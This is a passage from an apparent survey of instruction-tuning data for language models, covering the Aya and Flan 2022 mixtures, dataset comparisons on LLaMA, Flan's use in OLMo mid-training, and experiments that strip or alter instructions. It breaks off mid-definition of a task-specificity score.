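The names of the mixtures don't reliably show who wrote the requests. The translated datasets include Dolly, which contains 15,000 requests and answers that Databricks employees wrote in English. They also include ShareGPT-Command, which began as about 62,000 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and shared online. Cohere's model Command generated new answers, and a translation model translated the prompts and answers into 93 languages. A large part of the "translation-heavy" mixture therefore consists of translated human-written requests, often with synthetic answers. The "other public datasets" are mostly recast, but they also include conversations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project.

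The team also trained mT0x, a version of mT5 fine-tuned on xP3x without the audit, as a baseline with the same languages. The next table compares the models. The held-out score is the average accuracy on XNLI, XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd. The other columns cover tasks from the training data, tested on new records. Translation is scored with a variant of BLEU, summarisation with ROUGE, and question answering by word overlap with the correct answer.

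| Model | Held-out tasks | Translation into English | Translation from English | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 (46 languages) | 72.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| mT0x | 65.8 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 76.1 |
| Aya, human-heavy | 73.9 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 77.9 |
| Aya, translation-heavy | 73.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 77.8 |
| Aya, template-heavy | 75.1 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 23.2 | 78.8 |

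The template-heavy mixture did best on the held-out tasks, in all of which the model chooses among fixed answers. It also did best in summarisation and question answering, probably because xP3x contains training records from the same datasets. The translation-heavy mixture did best in translation, especially into English.

Üstün and colleagues compared only the template-heavy and translation-heavy models on open-ended requests. They used prompts that Aya's contributors had written in five languages, and used GPT-4 to judge which answer was better. The translation-heavy model won 47% of the comparisons and the template-heavy one won 31%, with the rest tied. They attribute the difference to the open-ended datasets they had picked for translation, and they made the translation-heavy version the final Aya model.

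Templates therefore helped with classification and seem to have been less useful for conversation, but the experiment can't isolate their effect, because changing one share of a mixture changes the others. The template-heavy model was trained on twice as much of the Aya Dataset as the other model, yet it did worse on prompts from that dataset's test set. The extra pairs written by fluent speakers did not make up for having fewer translated requests and fewer answers from Command.

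The results for the human-heavy mixture are harder to interpret. Human-written data make up 25% of it, or 6.25 million examples drawn from a dataset of fewer than 200,000, so the model saw each pair about 31 times. Üstün and colleagues report that this mixture commonly did worst, and they suspect overfitting. Their scores are less clear, since the human-heavy model matched the translation-heavy one on held-out tasks and did slightly better in summarisation and question answering. They left it out of the preference test, so nobody knows how it would have done on the kind of request its data best represent.

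### Aya against mT0

Professional annotators also compared the final Aya model's answers with those of mT0 and mT0x on 200 Dolly prompts in up to seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Serbian. They preferred Aya to mT0x 75% of the time and to mT0 80% of the time.

The comparison with mT0 is more informative because the two models share a base model and score almost the same on the held-out tasks, 72.9% for mT0 and 73.9% for Aya. Yet judges preferred Aya's answers in four of five comparisons. Accuracy on new classification tasks is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will handle a user's request. OpenAI had found a similar split with InstructGPT. Labelers preferred its supervised version to the FLAN and T0 models, but that version gained almost nothing on RTE.

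Length accounts for much of the difference. In the languages the team measured, mT0's answers averaged 49 characters and Aya's 310. Üstün and colleagues attribute mT0's short answers to the many classification templates in its training data, an effect its creators had also described. The length correction in the loss can't explain the gap, because Aya's training weighted examples equally too. The average length of the targets isn't very informative either. It is 780 characters in the audited xP3x, more than the 501 in the Aya Dataset, probably because a few datasets of legal texts and how-to articles raise the average.

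Annotators preferred Aya's answers to mT0's because they addressed the prompt more fully and contained less nonsense, while mT0 sometimes replied in English to prompts in Hindi or Arabic. They still did not find Aya's answers especially good, and reported repetition, grammatical mistakes, odd word choices and false statements. Üstün and colleagues suspect that translation errors in the training data contributed to these flaws.

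The comparison favoured Aya in several ways. The 200 test prompts came from Dolly, and although the team held them out of training, Aya had trained on translations of the rest of Dolly, some 1.6 million examples. InstructGPT had a similar advantage when OpenAI tested it on prompts from the Playground. mT0x was also a weak baseline. More than half of its training data came from three datasets that the team left at full size, and it scored seven points below mT0 on the held-out tasks. Üstün and colleagues attribute that drop to the unbalanced data, not to the larger number of languages.

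The 204,000 human-written pairs can't explain Aya's advantage either, since they made up only a tenth of the final mixture. In a further experiment, the team added the data sources one after another. Most of the gain on held-out tasks came with the first step, which combined the audit of xP3x with new templates, so their effects can't be separated. GPT-4's preference for the model rose with each addition, including the last, the Aya Dataset.

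The synthetic answers may have mattered as much as any of these. ShareGPT-Command's targets are the longest of any source, averaging 1,080 characters, and it makes up more than twice as much of the final mixture as the Aya Dataset does. When the team asked Aya to refuse harmful requests, its refusals often included a statement, in the user's language, that it was a model trained by Cohere. Üstün and colleagues assume it learned this from Command.

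## The Flan 2022 Collection and later open mixtures

Aya combined recast data with translated, synthetic and human-written requests. More than a year earlier, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google had tested how well a model could perform when trained almost entirely on recast data. They pooled FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with smaller datasets for reasoning, dialogue and programming to create the Flan 2022 Collection, also known as Flan v2, which has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. They fine-tuned T5 and Google's PaLM on it to produce Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters.

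In January 2023, *The Flan Collection* followed with experiments that removed parts of this recipe one at a time.

### What each part of the recipe added

Earlier collections mostly used one kind of prompt. Flan 2022 mixes zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, and the chain-of-thought answers give the reasoning before the result. The templates also vary in whether the instruction comes before or after the solved examples, and in whether multiple-choice questions list the options.

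FLAN's data, together with the new dialogue and programming tasks, make up 46% of the training mixture. P3 supplies 28% and Super-NaturalInstructions 25%, which leaves very little for the chain-of-thought data.

The table gives results for T5 models with 3 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and BBH consists of 23 hard tasks from BIG-bench. Neither was in the training data. "With reasoning" means the model was prompted to give the steps as well as the answer.

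| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, few-shot | BBH with reasoning, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| without tuned mixture weights | 45.4 | 45.8 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| without few-shot templates | 47.3 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
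| FLAN (2021) only | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| P3 only | 46.1 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 26.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions only | 35.6 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 12.5 |

Reversed tasks, in which the model receives the answer and writes the question, had the largest effect on zero-shot MMLU. Removing them made no difference to zero-shot scores on tasks from the training mixture, so they helped by preparing the model for new tasks. Leaving out the few-shot templates raised zero-shot scores on two of the five groups of tests, although the paper's summary reports that mixing prompt formats improved performance in every setting.

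The reasoning data mattered most when the model had to write out its reasoning. Without it, the score on BBH with reasoning fell by about two-thirds, while MMLU fell by three to six points. In another experiment, the team weighted all sources equally and left out one at a time. Leaving out the chain-of-thought data lowered scores on reasoning tests from 41.4 to 29.1 but lowered MMLU by only half a point. MMLU fell by 1.6 points without FLAN and by 2.6 without the part of P3 that FLAN lacked. Most of the improvement on knowledge questions thus came from ordinary recast datasets.

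Flan-T5 also casts doubt on the FLAN team's explanation that small models had got worse because about forty training tasks used up their capacity. Every size of T5 except the smallest kept improving on MMLU as the training set grew to include all the tasks.

The number of tasks doesn't fully explain the differences in performance either. About 94% of the tasks used to train OPT-IML, a model with 175 billion parameters, are also in Flan 2022. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 still beat OPT-IML on MMLU, by 50.3 to 49.1 zero-shot and 52.4 to 47.1 few-shot. *The Flan Collection* suggests that the most likely reasons in the data are its mixed formats and more varied templates, but the base models differed too.

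### Flan-PaLM on open-ended prompts

These tests all have fixed answers, but Chung and colleagues also had people compare Flan-PaLM with the untuned PaLM on open-ended prompts, and the judges preferred Flan-PaLM. *The Flan Collection* cites this result as a sign that training on recast tasks alone can lead a model to give answers people like better, without expensive demonstrations or ratings. It is the strongest evidence that recast data can help a model with ordinary requests.

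An untuned model is a weak baseline, however. OpenAI's labelers had likewise rated models trained on FLAN and T0 data above plain GPT-3, but below a model trained on answers written for users. The two findings are compatible, since recast data can teach a base model to respond to a request and a model trained on written answers can still respond better.

It is also unclear which part of Flan 2022 produced the improvement. The collection contains dialogue and written-out reasoning as well as one-word labels, but the experiments that removed parts of it used only tests with fixed answers.

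### Instructions from models and volunteers

Other researchers meanwhile collected instructions without starting from labelled datasets. For *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 generated about 82,000 training examples, some of which share an instruction. Alpaca's 52,002 examples came from Davinci-003, a later OpenAI model. Synthetic instructions are cheap to produce, but they reflect the weaknesses of the model that generates them.

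People wrote the examples in Dolly and OpenAssistant, both of which later became part of Aya's training data. ShareGPT combines human-written and model-generated text by pairing users' prompts with the chatbots' original replies.

By mid-2023, developers could choose among recast, human-written and synthetic data, all of which were called instruction data. Few had compared the three kinds under the same conditions.

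### One base model, twelve datasets

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of twelve datasets. They converted every dataset to the same chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and computed the loss only on the assistant's text. The shared format largely removes the differences in layout that had complicated comparisons between T0 and Tk-Instruct. They sampled 100,000 examples from Flan 2022 so that it would not dwarf the other datasets.

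They measured preference with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with one from Davinci-003 and picked the better. The table also shows GSM8K (school mathematics), TyDiQA (question answering in several languages) and HumanEval (programming, with ten attempts per problem). All figures are percentages except those for TyDiQA, which measure word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100.

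| Training data | Kind | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Flan 2022 | recast | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | recast | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-thought data | recast, with written reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
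| Dolly | human-written | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | human-written | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | synthetic | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | synthetic | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | synthetic | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | users' prompts, models' answers | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |

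Of the twelve datasets, Flan 2022 and Super-NaturalInstructions produced the two best scores on MMLU and the two worst on AlpacaEval. The model with the best MMLU score lost 97% of its comparisons on open-ended requests. OpenAssistant was tenth on MMLU and third on AlpacaEval. But ShareGPT was third on MMLU and first on AlpacaEval, so a high score on one did not always mean a low score on the other.

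The chain-of-thought data again had a specific effect, raising the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions instead lowered GSM8K to 4.0 and BBH to 4.5. The prompts for both tests ask for written reasoning, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data with few examples of it makes a model lose some of its ability to reason this way. The model trained on Flan 2022, which contains some chain-of-thought data, did not lose that ability.

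Human authorship doesn't explain the preference scores. People wrote both Dolly and OpenAssistant from scratch, yet their win rates were 13.7% and 58.1%. On average, OpenAssistant's answers are more than twice as long as Dolly's, and ShareGPT's are more than eleven times as long as Flan 2022's.

OpenAI's comparison with FLAN and T0 could not separate the effect of the answers from that of the instructions, but comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca comes closer. GPT4-Alpaca uses the same 52,002 instructions as Alpaca, but its answers come from GPT-4 and are two and a half times as long. With these answers, the win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%, while MMLU rose by less than two points. The answers evidently account for much of how good a dataset looks on open-ended requests. However, GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may have favoured a model trained on its own style.

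Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of different tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues doubt that token counts alone explain GPT-4's ratings, but they warn that those ratings can hide differences in ability. They also asked 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 instructions. This human evaluation didn't include models trained on single datasets, so the 3.2% for Flan 2022 is based only on GPT-4's ratings. It did include a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the team's "human data mixture" and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with added output from OpenAI's models. The smaller model had the higher win rate in GPT-4's ratings, but the human judges found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

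That human data mixture combined Flan 2022, the chain-of-thought data, Dolly and OpenAssistant, so the team counted templated records as human-authored. People had written the requests and answers from scratch in only about a fifth of the examples. Even so, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture won 35.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 3.2% for one trained on Flan 2022 alone. Its MMLU score of 50.2 was nearly the same as the Flan-only model's. This result supports the suggestion by OpenAI's InstructGPT team to combine the two kinds of data. Adding GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and a set of programming instructions raised the win rate to 56.5%. This larger mixture had the best average over all the tests, and the team named the models trained on it Tülu.

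### Recast data in fine-tuning since 2024

The Allen Institute for AI, where much of the Camels team worked, has continued to publish its training data in full. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) list 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, of which 89,982 (9.6%) come from Flan 2022. They describe Flan 2022 as a large compilation of classical NLP tasks and include it for diversity. In their table of sources, they list it under "knowledge recall", a much narrower role than the FLAN team claimed for instruction tuning in 2021.

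Mathematics and programming account for about half of the prompts, and most of these are synthetic. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, supplies another 100,000. The team left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used for training.

The 9.6% probably overstates Flan's influence on the model, because Flan's answers are mostly short and Lambert and colleagues chose a loss that weights every token equally, without xP3's length correction.

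They also didn't measure what the Flan prompts contribute, so Flan's place in the recipe depends on earlier results and the team's judgment. They did test other parts of the mixture by removing them one at a time. Leaving out WildChat, for example, lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a newer version of AlpacaEval from 12.4 to 7.5.

Researchers still recast datasets and call the result instruction data. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged three collections of moral judgments and had GPT-5.2 write the templates. The collections used different moral categories, so Zeng and Mai trained classifiers to fill in missing labels. They then mixed the result with Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Apart from the machine-generated templates and labels, the procedure is the same as that of FLAN and P3.

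Others use the same term for data with no recast component. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tested methods for choosing the most useful tenth of a dataset. Their two "instruction-tuning datasets" were GPT4-Alpaca and WizardLM, which uses a model to rewrite simple prompts into harder ones. Both are synthetic, so the paper's findings apply to synthetic data.

### The move into mid-training

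Recast data now also appear earlier in training. Developers of recent models often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning. During this stage, the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen mix, while its updates shrink towards zero.

The mid-training corpus for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's language model of late 2024, included Flan data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, lists 17 billion tokens of it, in 57.3 million documents, under the heading "instruction data". The developers drew mixes of three sizes from this corpus. The OLMo 2 rows below come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which gives the composition of each mix. A model that the Allen Institute released in January 2025 also used the 100-billion-token mix, according to a later revision of *OLMoE* (2024).

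| Training data | Stage | Share from Flan | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.6% | prompts |
| OLMo 2, 50-billion-token mix | Mid-training | 16.6% | tokens |
| OLMo 2, 100-billion-token mix | Mid-training | 16.7% | tokens |
| OLMo 2, 300-billion-token mix | Mid-training | 11.3% | tokens |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | 5.0% | tokens |
| Olmo 3 Think | Supervised fine-tuning | none listed | prompts |

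OLMo 2 had recast data in both mid-training and fine-tuning, since its developers fine-tuned it with the Tülu 3 recipe. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a successor with less recast data. They reduced Flan's share of the mid-training mix to 5.0% and added 1.1% from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, some of which is itself Flan. About 8% of the mix consists of "thinking traces", long passages of reasoning that other models generated. Flan is absent from the sources for fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering. But the developers may not have given up fine-tuning on recast data, since the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, build on OLMo 2's mixture.

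Olmo 3 used far more recast data in mid-training than Tülu 3 used in fine-tuning, even though it made up only 5.0% of Olmo 3's mid-training data. Those 5 billion tokens come from 14.8 million documents, more than 160 times the number of Flan prompts in Tülu 3, but they are less than a thousandth of all the tokens Olmo 3 was trained on.

All these recipes come from one institute, so they can't show what the rest of the field does. But other developers mixed such tasks into pretraining before OLMo. *The Flan Collection* lists two such models, ExT5 from 2021 and GLM-130B from 2022.

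There is little direct evidence that Flan helps at this stage. The OLMo 2 developers compared a mix of web and mathematical text with one in which about 7% was instruction data, nearly all of it Flan. With the instruction data, MMLU rose from 62.3 to 63.1 and a group of free-answer tasks from 69.7 to 70.2, but the score on 200 mathematics questions fell from 52.0 to 46.5, a difference of eleven questions. When the mixes had no mathematical text, the one with instruction data scored 46.0 on those questions, against 28.5 without it. The developers had also removed code and other sources, however, so the gain can't be attributed to Flan.

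Ettinger and colleagues kept Flan because small trial runs showed improvements in question answering. In a larger test, they removed the instruction data and the thinking traces together while holding the total number of tokens constant. The average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8, with the largest drop in mathematics, from 48.7 to 43.1. The thinking traces contain a lot of mathematics and may account for most of that drop. They also found that Flan's templates often wrapped complete benchmark records, which complicates comparisons between base models.

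### What "base model" means after mid-training

Ettinger and colleagues call the model produced by these stages Olmo 3 Base. It fits the older sense of "base model" because it was trained only to predict text, but that text included millions of prompts with answers.

The mathematics shows how little separates the two kinds of training. If a document consists of a prompt *x* followed by an answer *y*, and the model trains on every token, its loss is

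$$-\log p_\theta(x, y) = -\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last term is the supervised fine-tuning loss. Training a model to predict the whole document therefore includes everything instruction tuning does with the same record, and also trains the model to predict the prompt. A model trained on Flan as ordinary text has already had some instruction tuning, in the broad sense of the term.

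The developers intended this overlap. They included the instruction data in mid-training to prepare the model for fine-tuning, and they tested candidate mixes partly by fine-tuning the resulting models and scoring those. However, they left the chat markers for the model to learn later. When they tried including the special tokens that mark conversation turns, the base model began to produce those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary words in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.0. The final mix separates turns only with blank lines.

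"Base model" has thus come to refer to a stage of production, and a model with that label may already have seen instruction data. Ji and colleagues stretched the term further in 2023 by applying it to Bloomz. In both cases, comparing the "base" model with its fine-tuned version measures only what the later data added. If Olmo 3 Base answers a question zero-shot, that does not show that the ability came from web text, although the same result might have shown this for the base model behind FLAN.

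Readers can make this correction for Olmo because its developers published the data for every stage. Many developers release a base model's parameters without its pretraining or mid-training data, so outsiders can't tell how many recast datasets it was trained on. In the Olmo 3 family, the checkpoint from the end of the first stage, before mid-training, is the closest to a base model in the older sense for experiments that need one.

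## Experiments that remove or alter the instruction

A model can do well on a held-out task without using the instruction. For example, a model that has learned to reply with one of the options in the prompt will beat an untuned model that continues the passage instead. Wei and colleagues did not rule out this possibility when they trained FLAN without templates, and Sanh and colleagues declined to explain why prompts had helped T0. Other researchers have since deleted instructions, shortened them or replaced them with nonsense to see how much worse a model performs.

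These experiments bear on whether a fine-tuned model uses the instruction it receives at test time and, if it does, whether it learned this from the instructions in its fine-tuning data or could already do so after pretraining. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a model might depend heavily on the user's wording and still have learned to do so entirely from web text.

### Inputs that give the task away

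An instruction can only make a difference if the input leaves the task open. The table uses an invented restaurant review.

| Input | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter shrugged. Labels: positive, negative | Give the label that fits the review. | negative |
| The soup was cold and the waiter shrugged. Labels: positive, negative | (a) Give the label that fits the review. (b) Give the label that does not fit the review. | (a) negative (b) positive |

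In the top row, a model could ignore the instruction and still answer correctly, because a review followed by two sentiment labels suggests only one task. In the bottom row, both instructions have the same input and permitted labels, so a model that ignores the instructions can get at most one of the two answers right.

Most recast data look like the top row. Each record has one label, and that label is the target answer in nearly all of the dataset's templates. The P3 templates that set a different task usually change the input as well. The Natural Instructions tasks that require a wrong answer are closer to the bottom row.

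### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI. Some described the task properly, and others described a different task or none. The correct answer was "yes" for entailment and "no" otherwise, whatever the template asked.

The experiments mainly measured how fast models learned with each template. ALBERT (a model with 235 million parameters), T5 and T0 were fine-tuned on between 4 and 256 labelled examples from RTE, while GPT-3 received its examples in the prompt. Every model learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. Misleading templates had no consistent effect across models. T0 did better with mildly misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, ALBERT did the reverse, and GPT-3 did about as well with either as with proper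 instructions.

These results are less damning than they seem, because labelled examples can reveal a task even when the instruction is odd. T0's zero-shot results are a better test, since T0 had not been trained on NLI data and was given no examples. The table shows whether proper instructions did significantly better than each alternative.

| Alternative | Example wording | T0, 3B | T0, 11B | T0++, 11B |
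|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | no | no | yes |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" | no | yes | yes |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." | no | yes | yes |
| No added text | premise and hypothesis only | yes | yes | yes |

The larger model and the larger training mixture made T0 more sensitive to what the prompt meant, but T0++ scored 78% with the template question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with the proper question "Are we justified in saying". The sentences in RTE are all grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the template put a complaint about English inflections between the two sentences.

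T0 made some use of the added text, because all three versions did worse without it. Its training had included paraphrase identification, which also presents two sentences and requires a yes-or-no answer, so the layout alone may have been enough to prompt it to compare the sentences.

The choice of answer words affected performance more than the question did. With 32 training examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment than when "no" did. T0 learned much faster when asked whether the paragraph starts with "the", with "yes" or "no" as answers, than when asked a proper NLI question with "cat" or "dog" as answers. Webson and Pavlick note that adults in another experiment learned an arbitrary pairing of this kind to 60% accuracy within 18 trials, while the models often struggled to reach 60% with 64 examples. But those adults were comparing quantities,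 which is easier than judging entailment. The study did not test people on its misleading prompts, so its claim that models use instructions differently from humans rests partly on assumptions about how people would respond.

### Definitions cut down to their labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions used during multitask training. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions once with the full task definitions and once with the definitions cut down to the permitted outputs. For the task of picking the middle sentence that makes a story implausible, the shortened definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks in which the model writes free text, such as question generation, they deleted the definition.

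The models trained and tested with the short definitions scored almost the same as those that used the original definitions, whether they were trained on 10 or 800 records per task. But every prompt in this experiment also contained two solved examples, which could have supplied the information missing from the short definitions.

Kung and Peng also kept the full definitions in the prompts but gave models false examples, with outputs in the right format that were wrong for their inputs. With up to 50 records per task, training on false examples did almost no harm. With 200, training on true examples worked slightly better. In each experiment, the part of the prompt they left intact may have made up for the part they damaged.

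Their test on T0 avoids this problem because T0's prompts contain no solved examples. They retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 with its classification prompts cut down to the labels and its other prompts removed. The retrained model scored 60.7 overall, compared with 61.9 for the model trained on the original prompts. It therefore performed nearly as well on T0's test tasks, even though it was given no questions in training or testing.

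To find out where the gains came from, one study compared the Super-NaturalInstructions model with a program that picks one of the valid labels at random. The program got 42.6% of classification answers exactly right. The untuned T5 scored about 13%, mostly because only 27% of its answers were valid labels. After training on one record per task, 97% of the model's answers were valid and 43% were correct, which is no better than guessing among the valid labels. With 200 records per task it reached 52%, about nine points above guessing. Learning the output format accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total improvement.

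Kung and Peng also examined T0, which had done poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions, and found that only 65% of its answers to the classification tasks were valid labels. When they restricted it to valid labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, higher than both the random program and a small Tk-Instruct model trained on ten records per task. Much of T0's deficit therefore came from the format of its answers, as the strict scoring had suggested.

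### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, used the same dataset but removed smaller pieces. Three of them labelled the text of every definition by what it described, such as the input, the action or the permitted labels. The team then retrained models with one kind of content missing throughout and tested them on 76 held-out tasks, again with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L.

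| Definition | Share of text kept | T5, 770M | T5, 3B | T5, 3B, classification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 47.6 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| Without secondary details | 56% | 48.0 | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| Without description of the input | 67% | 50.0 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Without label information | 80% | 43.6 | 43.9 | 55.3 |
| Words in random order | 100% | 45.3 | 48.6 | 64.1 |
| No definition | 0% | 43.6 | 44.3 | 55.6 |
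| Task category, domain and label list only | not applicable | 46.8 | 53.2 | 73.4 |

Deleting the label information removed only a fifth of the definition's text, but the models then performed no better than they did with no definition. They could do without secondary details that made up nearly half of the text. A short list of facts about the task, including its permitted labels, worked about as well as the full prose. The list also included the name of the task category, so it resembles the tags that Wei and colleagues tried in FLAN.

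The models still seem to have learned more than which words to output. Yin and colleagues distinguish a list of the labels from an explanation of what each label means. In the Super-NaturalInstructions definition of RTE, the explanation would be the part about what "1" and "0" stand for. Where training had already included a task's labels, leaving out the list made no difference, but leaving out the explanations lowered scores by 13.2 points. "Yes" means different things in different tasks, and the models evidently used the definition to find out which meaning applied.

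The effect also depends on model size. Without the explanations, classification scores fell by 2.8 points for the smaller T5 and 9.5 for the larger one. Kung and Peng used the smaller size for most of their experiments, which may be why deleting everything except the labels seemed to lower scores so little.

A second method used models trained on complete definitions and deleted phrases only at test time, keeping each deletion that did not lower the score. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this left 41% of the text and raised the score on new records from 50.3 to 53.1. The remaining definitions were often ungrammatical fragments. They retained 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the descriptions of the input. The procedure needs 100 labelled examples of each test task to choose the deletions, so it could not be used on a new task. It still shows that much of the wording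 either did not help the model or lowered its score.

### Training on answers alone

These retraining experiments left the instruction out of both training and testing. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) left it out of training only, which tests whether fine-tuning on instructions is what teaches a model to follow them.

The method, called response tuning, replaces the prompt *x* with an empty string, so the loss becomes −log *p*(*y*) instead of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), and the model trains on good responses without the requests. The data came from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs of requests and responses. At test time the models received AlpacaEval's requests as usual, and a language model judged their responses against those of a model trained on the complete LIMA pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

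They also trained models on pairs from a single narrow task. The poetry data, for instance, contain 571 requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, 7B: win rate | OLMo, 7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
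| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered in prose when asked about the names of US states. The mathematics model also gave general answers, but tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. Only the chess model kept producing chess games whatever the request.

A test on the untuned models suggests why this works. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether a model gives the response paired with a request a higher probability than a response to a different request. The untuned Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the LIMA-tuned version 77.4%, so the untuned model could already match responses to requests. But it gave even higher probability to text that was not a response, and fine-tuning on responses of almost any kind corrected that.

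The team needed only three handwritten rules, which adjust Llama 2's word probabilities without any training. The first steadily raises the probability of ending the text, the second discourages repeated words, and the third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. With all three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than the model trained on poems.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tried response tuning on newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and had people judge some of the answers. The judges found most of those answers acceptable. When the training responses included refusals that explained a safety policy, the models learned to refuse dangerous requests, although they had never seen a dangerous request paired with a refusal.

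Including instructions in the training data helps the model follow requests more precisely. On InFoBench, which breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 met 77% of the requirements after training on complete pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. One prompt asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each question, separated by a semicolon. The model trained on responses alone put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

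### What this does to both sides of the argument

Response tuning weakens the case that templates teach a model to follow instructions. If a model can learn to answer recipe requests from a few hundred poems, then the success of FLAN or T0 on a new kind of question does not show that thousands of templates taught it to read questions, since it may mainly have learned to give an answer and stop.

The result weakens the case for human-written instructions just as much. LIMA's pairs come largely from question-and-answer sites and its creators' own writing. Removing every request left the model about seven points below an even score, whereas training on the responses had raised its score by about forty. Most of LIMA's contribution therefore did not depend on who wrote the requests, because the model never saw them. A developer who argues that recast data fail because no person wrote the prompts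 has to explain why removing human-written prompts made so little difference.

The answers are harder to do without than the instructions, as the comparison of Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca had suggested. Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor An and colleagues tried response tuning on bare labels, but a model trained on "yes", "no" and "entailment" would presumably learn to give short answers, as BLOOMZ did.

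These results support only a limited conclusion. A win rate of 23% is far below 50%, and Hewitt and colleagues set a low bar by treating anything above roughly 10% as a sign of reasonable answers. They also could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen instruction data in pretraining, so they included a version of OLMo to which its developers had not deliberately added any, and the results were similar. The same experiment would be harder to interpret on a recent base model such as Olmo 3 Base, because its mid-training included Flan data.

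### Scoring how much an instruction matters

If some examples need their instructions and others don't, a developer could try to keep only those that do. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a way to tell them apart. Write *i* for the instruction, *u* for the input and *y* for the answer. For each input, a language model invents *K* other instructions that someone might plausibly give, without seeing the answer. The score is

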